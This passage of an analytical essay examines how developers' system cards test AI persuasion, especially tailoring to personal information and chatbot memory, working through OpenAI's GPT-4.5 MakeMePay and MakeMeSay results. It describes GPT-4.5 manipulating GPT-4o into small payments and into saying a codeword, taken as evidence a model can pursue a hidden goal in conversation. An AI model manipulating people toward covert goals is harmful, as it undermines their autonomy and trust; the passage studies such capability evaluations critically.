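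Developers would have to pay for new participants each time they changed a model. OpenAI seems to have avoided this cost even for its simpler tests with people. In the *o3-mini System Card*, the two human persuasion tests used a nearly finished version of the model, while every other evaluation used the final one. OpenAI judged that the earlier results were still valid because the final version had received only a little more training. Tailoring would cost much more to test, since its effect may be a small fraction of the total persuasive effect and would then take many more participants to detect.

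Privacy concerns may also discourage developers from testing tailored persuasion, although none of these documents says so. The most realistic test of a chatbot with memory would use people's real conversations, which raises problems of consent and anonymity. Tailoring messages to answers from a short questionnaire would avoid most of these problems, so privacy explains the lack of tests with real histories better than the lack of any tailoring test.

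Finally, developers may expect tailoring to have little effect. In their review of earlier research, Akbulut and colleagues cite both the small effect in the British studies and the larger effects that Matz and colleagues found, and call the evidence conflicting. A developer with money for one more condition could reasonably spend it on another country or subject, because Google DeepMind found large differences between countries and between subjects. But the small effect comes from tailoring to profiles and brief statements of opinion, so it's a weaker reason not to test products with long memories.

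### Working through the GPT-4.5 card

OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from early 2025, is a good one to practise on because its persuasion section is short. OpenAI rated the model's persuasion risk as "medium" and reported state-of-the-art results. The section's only tests are MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, neither of which had human participants.

In MakeMePay, each model was told one fact about its audience, that GPT-4o had been awarded money. GPT-4.5 evidently used its information about the situation, since OpenAI found that it had developed a strategy of asking for small amounts, as in "Even just $2 or $3 from the $100 would help me immensely." But every model in the comparison was told about the money, so the test can't show what difference this information made.

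GPT-4.5 obtained a payment from GPT-4o in 57 per cent of conversations, more than any other OpenAI model tested. With 1,000 conversations, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way. The test had no control condition to show how often GPT-4o would pay if simply asked for the money, without manipulation. If it would pay 50 per cent of the time, most of GPT-4.5's 57 per cent would have nothing to do with skill at persuasion.

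Which model ranks as the most persuasive also depends on the outcome measured. GPT-4.5 was best at getting GPT-4o to pay something, but deep research, OpenAI's system for long research tasks, obtained the most money, averaging $21 per conversation, or 21 per cent of the total available. GPT-4.5 would have averaged only $1.71 if every payment to it had been $3. In MakeMeSay, GPT-4.5 succeeded 72 per cent of the time and deep research only 24 per cent.

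A later survey would be meaningless here because GPT-4o has no memory of the conversation unless OpenAI supplies one. Unlike a person who gives money away, GPT-4o also loses nothing by paying, since it only has to write that it is paying.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4.5 was better than the company's other tested models at getting GPT-4o to make small payments and to say a codeword. This is some evidence that the model can pursue a hidden goal in conversation. The tests don't show how many people the model would persuade, or how much more persuasive it would be if it knew their age, politics or reasons for their views.

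OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem in the card, writing that real-world risk also depends on how content is personalised, spread at scale and presented over time. It added that it was reconsidering its approach. A few weeks later it removed persuasion from its tracked categories.

### Whether a generic result is a lower bound

In the same card, OpenAI warns that its results are probably lower bounds on what the model can do, because better prompts or additional tools could raise them. Whether this reasoning extends to tailoring depends on what the result is meant to predict. If it does extend, a model must be at least as persuasive with personal information as without it.

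A test that uses only generic messages gives a lower bound on what a skilled campaign could achieve with the model, provided that the audience and the task stay the same. A campaign that has profiles can test both personalised and generic messages and use whichever work better, so it will do at least as well as with generic messages alone, apart from errors in its tests.

A chatbot that automatically receives everything it has stored about a user may be less persuasive as a result. Tailored messages sometimes did worse than generic ones in the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts. A model that remembers a user may also be less likely to contradict them.

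Other differences between a test and a product can outweigh the effect of tailoring, making the product more or less persuasive than the test suggests. Study participants are paid for their attention, while users can close the window. Safety training may also prevent the released model from attempting what the test measured, as when o1 refused to write political messages. But a user may trust a familiar assistant more than a participant trusts an unknown chatbot. Results from a simulated audience don't set an upper or lower limit on the effect on real people.

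When a developer has tested its model on people, a reader can work out how much tailoring would have to add to change the conclusion. Suppose a developer considers a persuasive effect of 12 points dangerous, and its generic chatbot has an effect of 8.5. Tailoring would have to add 3.5 points, about eight times the 0.43 points in the British studies, so using a short profile would be unlikely to raise the effect to 12. If the generic effect were 11.8 points, an extra 0.43 would cross the threshold, and the developer would need to test tailoring before calling the model safe.

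### Products that remember their users

Adding 0.43 points to the result in a system card would not give a reliable estimate for a chatbot that remembers its users, because researchers have yet to isolate the effect of a real conversation history on persuasion.

Such a product also differs from the model in the test in ways other than the history. Its users return by choice, sometimes every day, and it can raise the same subject repeatedly. OpenAI noted in the GPT-4.5 card that the influence operations it had detected often involved repeated exposure or emotional reliance. Google DeepMind's participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro once, about a subject the experiment had largely chosen for them. One such session could have a smaller or larger effect than months of use.

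When a campaign or company uses a model to write messages for other people, it supplies the personal information itself, so it hardly matters whether the developer's chatbot has a memory. Akbulut and colleagues did not assess this use of Gemini 3 Pro. For generated letters and advertisements, the academic comparisons of tailored and generic messages are better evidence than a test of conversations, even though most of the comparisons used older models.
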